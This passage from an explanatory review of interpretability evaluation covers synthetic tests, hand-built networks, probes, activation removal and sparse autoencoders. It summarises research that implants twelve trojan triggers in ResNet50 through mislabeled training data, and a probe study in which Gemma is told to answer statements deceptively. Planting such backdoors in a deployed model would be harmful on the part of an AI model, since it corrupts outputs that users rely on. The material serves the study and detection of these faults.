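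The measured answer applies only to the kind of change the researchers made, such as the one-step reductions in the table data. With the bird images, a network trained on some birds without beaks has to learn to classify them by other parts, so it may rely on a wider range of parts than a network trained only on complete birds. Real datasets seldom include examples with parts missing, and researchers can't remove a tumour from an X-ray as cleanly as they can remove a beak from a cartoon bird.

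### Building the network by hand

Researchers can also skip training and set a network's weights themselves. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents small networks built this way, each with a matching dataset. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function. In one network, a yes/no feature cancels another feature's effect, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a value of zero matters, as when a heart rate of zero means the heart has stopped.

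Lee and colleagues chose this design because an answer derived from the data may not describe the model that training produces. A hand-built network removes this uncertainty, so any mismatch between an explanation and the network cannot be due to training. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

However, knowing every weight doesn't settle how much credit each feature should get. In the test with a meaningful zero, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero must give the zero-valued feature a score of zero, because its value equals the baseline. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure, but someone who wanted to know how the input differs from zero would not. Lee and colleagues also list no correct scores for arbitrary logical formulas, even though the network follows a known formula exactly.

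The hand-built networks are very unrealistic because they compute rules that a person could write in one line, while a trained network may spread a rule over thousands of weights and mix it with others. They are also used only in the tests on tables. For images, the expected answer is a mask of the foreground object, which is reasonable only if a network has learned to ignore the background.

### Implanted faults

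In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) added known faults to a realistic network. They took ResNet50, a standard image network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, and trained it further on data that included deliberately mislabeled images. The network learned twelve "trojans", which are associations between a trigger and a wrong class. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face linked to "bullfrog". Four were textures or styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork linked to "cicada".

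The researchers then tested how often each trigger produced the chosen class in new images. The pasted pictures worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the ordinary objects only 31% to 43%. These figures are direct evidence of what the network responds to, at least for triggers that they could insert without changing much else.

They used the trojans to test tools that generate images meant to show what makes a network choose a class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time on average with the best single tool, and 49% with images from all nine tools together.

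Strong reliance did not make a trigger easy to find. With the best tool, 98% of people identified the fork, which worked in less than a third of images, but only 1% identified the jaguar pattern, which worked in 98% of images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people chose among words for ordinary objects and among pictures for styles. Still, a tool's success seems to depend heavily on whether it can draw the trigger.

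Implanting a fault guarantees that there is one correct answer, but there may be others. ResNet50 had already learned a lot about bullfrogs before anyone added the smiley face. A tool that produces a green, froglike texture may be showing something the network uses, but the test counts this as a failure unless people can recognise the smiley face. The four-square example has the same problem, but here it occurs in a network that nobody fully understands. Casper and colleagues also note that implanted triggers tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

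### From synthetic data to real data

Graph benchmarks provide some evidence that rankings of methods on synthetic data do not carry over to other data. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found that personalized PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient methods did better on graphs with a more complex structure. Personalized PageRank scores nodes by how easily a random walk from a chosen node reaches them. It never uses the classifier, so its success shows only that the planted patterns were close to the nodes being classified. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a similar reversal in the work of Agarwal and colleagues, where SubgraphX was best on generated graphs but gradient methods led on three real datasets. In other comparisons, the best method also changed with the type of network.

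Some of these reversals may come from differences in scoring. Without known answers, researchers usually score methods on real graphs by how much the model's output changes when they remove the part of the graph the method picked out, not by whether that part matches a known answer. Better data would help, but *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) notes that synthetic graphs often lack the complexity of real ones, while real datasets with known explanations are difficult or impossible to make.

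Making synthetic images look more real may not help much. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured body parts, and their results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions, which carried no information about the species. Real images are harder because almost everything in them, including the background, is slightly informative.

Failing a synthetic test is stronger evidence about a method than passing one. If a method credits square 2 in a network that we know ignores it, the method can credit features a model doesn't use, even if it succeeds on real photographs. A method that correctly credits square 1 may still fail on a network with 50,000 inputs and many overlapping rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore describe synthetic tests as a complement to tests in real applications, not a replacement.

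A method's failure on synthetic data counts against it only if the reference answer describes the model and the method is meant to answer the same question. The failure should also not depend on a peculiarity of the data, such as graph nodes that carry no information. Casper and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own negative results because they used only twelve trojans and one type of survey. But their participants had an easier task than an auditor does, because they knew that a fault existed and chose from a list of eight options. No tool helped more than 26% of them identify the wood grain, although the wood grain changed the network's answer 82% of the time. The same tools are unlikely to be much better at revealing a fainter texture that nobody planted.

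## Does the same problem arise for features found inside a network?

The tests so far change a classifier's inputs or training data and look at its outputs. Researchers can also look at a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. Being able to predict a sentence's tense from them therefore doesn't show that the network uses tense, just as a correlation between tense and the label wouldn't.

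### What a probe measures

To look for a property, researchers usually train a probe, the kind of small classifier described earlier, on the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations. Suppose that the network's output is another weighted sum, $u\cdot h$, and that $w$ has length 1. We can remove what the probe reads by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies in the direction of $w$:

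$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w.$$

The output then falls by

$$u\cdot h-u\cdot h'=(w\cdot h)(u\cdot w).$$

The probe's accuracy depends only on the first factor. The second factor depends on how later layers use the activations, and it can be zero even if the probe is never wrong. Most networks have several layers after the probed one, so in practice researchers have to measure the second factor by removing the direction and running the rest of the network.

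Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a "rich catalogue" of the information in networks' activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). One early worry was that a probe might learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. For example, a probe could recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is a verb (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

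Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using random labels to check for this. Each word gets a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and a second probe learns to predict it. The difference between the accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is the probe's *selectivity*. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike natural language, because "love" could not be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. It also objects that the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation.

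A selective probe still shows only that the information is present in the network. It may also detect a different property from the one it is named after. In the experiment with 37 text features, when two features always occurred together in the training data, the probes mostly tracked the stronger one.

### Decodable but useless in training

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training data in which verb tense carried no information about the label. They kept only the MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, using the activations of networks trained on this data.

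For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%. The words that indicated the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorised words can't explain these figures.

Much of the information came from the lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training, which an earlier program had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the accuracy for tense fell to about 63% in both cases. In another experiment, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", which is XOR with the labels reversed. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random.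 A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

These results show that a network doesn't necessarily need a property for its task just because a probe can find it. They don't prove that tense had no effect on the networks' outputs. Training on only the past tense gives a network no incentive to learn how to treat the present, but its output might still change if it were given a present-tense input. Testing this would require editing the tense of the inputs, as in the earlier tests of reliance.

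### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by deleting that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common value. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict the words of a text. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

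Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common guess | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
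| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points, far more than the random control did. The last row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

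The result for phrase boundaries comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random control lowered it to 57.3%. The table also covers only BERT's last layer. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did more damage when the word was hidden, so BERT may use them there and no longer need them at the end.

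### Brackets

Nobody knows exactly which properties a network needs to process natural language, so Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task with explicit rules in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The basic version had 20 kinds of bracket, and each closing bracket had to match the most recent bracket still open.

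The study examined three variables. Depth is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. The third variable is the most recent bracket still open, which determines the only closing bracket allowed. The networks' predictions were at least 98% accurate for pairs ten or more positions apart. Probes' estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but only 0.35 with the true distance.

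The networks had two layers. In the second, attention gave about 98% of its weight or more to the matching open bracket. Sharma and colleagues compared the effects of removing directions and of blocking attention:

| Change to the network | Loss of accuracy on distant pairs |
|---|---|
| Removing the probe's directions for depth | 0 points |
| Removing two of the probe's directions for distance | 0 points |
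| Removing two random directions | 20 points |
| Blocking attention to the matching bracket | 97 points |
| Blocking attention to a random position | 1 point |

The distance figures come from the basic version of the task, and the others come from harder versions. They show convincingly that the networks depend on finding the matching bracket.

The zeros are less conclusive because the probes read the final layer. Attention has already found the bracket by then, so removing directions there seems to come too late to affect the search. When the researchers instead removed 8 to 32 of the probes' directions from the vectors that determine attention, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the fall may come from general damage to the network. They still accept that the search probably uses these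 directions.

The same removal method also had little effect when applied to a variable that the network certainly needs. A probe could identify the most recent open bracket perfectly from the final layer, but removing the direction it found did far less damage than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses this variable in its attention and not in the final activations. But the network computes its prediction from those activations, so they must contain the information about which bracket to close. More likely, the removal left enough of that information behind for the network to use. Removing depth could have had no effect for the same reason.

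### Splitting a true/false probe into parts

Probes look for properties that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items "features", but we'll call them units to distinguish them from features of the input. Each unit $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activity $f_i$, which is zero for most inputs. The activations are approximately

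$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The second formula splits a probe's score into contributions from the units. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used it to study a probe for whether a statement is true. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

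The researchers ranked 16,384 units by how closely their directions matched the probe's, ignoring the sign. They made a second ranking by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each unit's activity. Only 2 of the top 16 units in one ranking were also in the top 16 of the other. They then removed sets of 16 units from the activations:

| Units removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
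|---|---|---|
| Units that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Units high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Units closest to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Units with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random units | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The units closest to the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as the units high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. One reason they changed so few is that closeness to the probe doesn't measure how active a unit is. A unit with $w\cdot d_i=0.9$ and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the score, while a unit with $w\cdot d_i=0.3$ and an activity of 4 contributes 1.2.

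The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so in this case the model did depend on what the probe read. Removing just the 16 units that contributed most to the probe's score had almost the same effect. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to rankings that don't account for activity.

It is also unclear what the effective units represent. In one run with 800 statements, removing 16 units changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so few answers could change from "False" to "True", but the removal still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The units might track truth, or they might make the word "True" more likely.

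### Units that match a property but never respond to it

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its units point in the right directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this criterion in a toy network that compresses 32 properties into 8 numbers and represents 22 of the properties well. Because the true direction of every property is known, Bal could find the best-matching unit for each property and check whether that unit became active when only that property was present.

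The standard measure of a match is absolute cosine similarity, and Bal counted 0.90 or more as a pass. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 properties passed, but the matching units for two of them never became active. In a deliberately poor one, 18 passed, and three of their matching units were inactive. The figure of up to 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matching units were inactive. The text identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the threshold, so the lower figures from the other two runs are more reliable.

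The two inactive units in the good autoencoder matched their properties almost perfectly, with similarities above 0.999. To save space, the toy network had stored pairs of properties in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$. Roughly, a unit with direction $d$ has the activity

$$f=\max(0,\;d\cdot h).$$

The unit's activity is 1 when the first property is present ($h=d$) and 0 when the second is present ($h=-d$). Its activity therefore has a correlation of 1 with the first property and -1 with the second, but the unit responds only to the first.

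This also means that a unit may be useless for detecting a property but still able to produce it. Forcing one of these inactive units to a negative value increased the output for its second property 310 times as much as the average for the others. The test has to use the right sign. The first version of Bal's program always pushed units in the positive direction, and a test case with a weight of −0.82 revealed the error. If an output is $\max(0,\,-0.82f)$, raising $f$ from 0 to 1 leaves it at zero, so the unit appears to have no effect, but lowering $f$ to −1 raises the output to 0.82.

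An inactive unit doesn't show that the network doesn't use the property, because the autoencoder is separate from the network. The toy network stored both properties of each pair and could reconstruct them. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2, a real language model, with 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching unit, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those units was inactive. Seven matches are too few to show much about how common the problem is.

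### Detecting an input and changing an output

People usually name a unit after the texts that activate it and then expect it to influence what the model writes about that subject. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores these two roles separately in two Gemma-2 models. Both scores use a list of the 20 words that the unit's direction would promote most if it were passed straight to the output. The input score is the share of the unit's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the unit raises the probability of a word on the list after a neutral opening such as "In my experience,".

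Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, and output scores were high in the last third. One unit in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. A unit in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

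A network can use a unit even if the unit has a low output score. When the researchers strongly amplified the "primary" unit, the model began to repeat "school". Later layers evidently responded to the unit by predicting what follows "primary" rather than "primary" itself.

Arad and colleagues report that steering the model towards a subject was two to three times as effective when they chose units with high output scores. They got that figure by comparing their results with those others had published earlier. In their own runs, steering improved from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

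Many units do affect the output in the expected way. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 208 tests of units that respond to a single word, each for one layer of a model and one kind of autoencoder. In 178 of the tests, deleting these units lowered the model's score for their word significantly more than deleting comparable units did.

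### Faults of interventions on activations

Changing activations is a better test of use than reading them, but it can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. Suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, are equal for every possible input, and a later layer adds $|a-b|$ to the output. This term is always zero in normal operation, but if a researcher sets $a$ to zero, the output changes and $a$ seems to matter. Edited inputs can be unnatural too, but a person can usually judge whether an edited sentence makes sense, which nobody can do for a list of thousands of activations.

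This kind of damage can be large. In the bracket experiment, removing two random directions out of 64 caused a 20-point drop. Pushing a language model too hard makes it produce nonsense, such as repeating the word "hair". Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that their model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the units high in both rankings reduced the activations' overall size by only about 6%. These checks rule out a general breakdown, but not a smaller distortion that happens to favour one answer.

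Activation patching avoids invented values by copying activations from a run on another real input. Sharma and colleagues replaced an open bracket with the wrong kind, which made the network choose the wrong closing bracket, and then copied in activations from the original sequence at the closing position. Copying activations from before the second layer's attention corrected none of the errors, while copying them from after it corrected all of them. The researchers point out that the second result was guaranteed, because the rest of the calculation depends only on the copied values. The first result is informative because it shows that the closing position did not yet have the information it needed. Although the copied values are realistic by themselves, combining them with activations from a different input can still create a state that no real input produces.

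Removing a feature can also take out too much or too little. Elazar and colleagues warn that their procedure may delete other properties that correlate with the intended one, as a word's position correlates with its grammatical role. The test meant to solve the problem of correlated features can therefore have the same problem. The procedure also removes only information that a linear probe can detect. After they deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

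Effects can also cancel. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the units that ranked highly on both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 units. It fell back to 10% with all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Someone who tested only the full set would greatly underestimate the role of the first 96.

A backup pathway can completely hide another pathway's role, like the second smoke detector in the earlier example. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. Blocking this attention alone did not do so in the fourth network, which also carried information about the subject through the first layer. Blocking both pathways destroyed its performance.

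Larger models may have many such alternatives. Cho and colleagues deleted single-word units and measured the word's rank among the model's candidates at that layer. In two models based on Llama, the rank stayed within twice its original value after 96% to 98% of deletions. The figure was 62% to 71% in all but one of the tests on Gemma models. The autoencoders and the models both differed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but the high figures suggest that other units often carried the same information. If deleting one unit has no effect, a researcher needs to delete its likely substitutes too before concluding that the network doesn't use the information.
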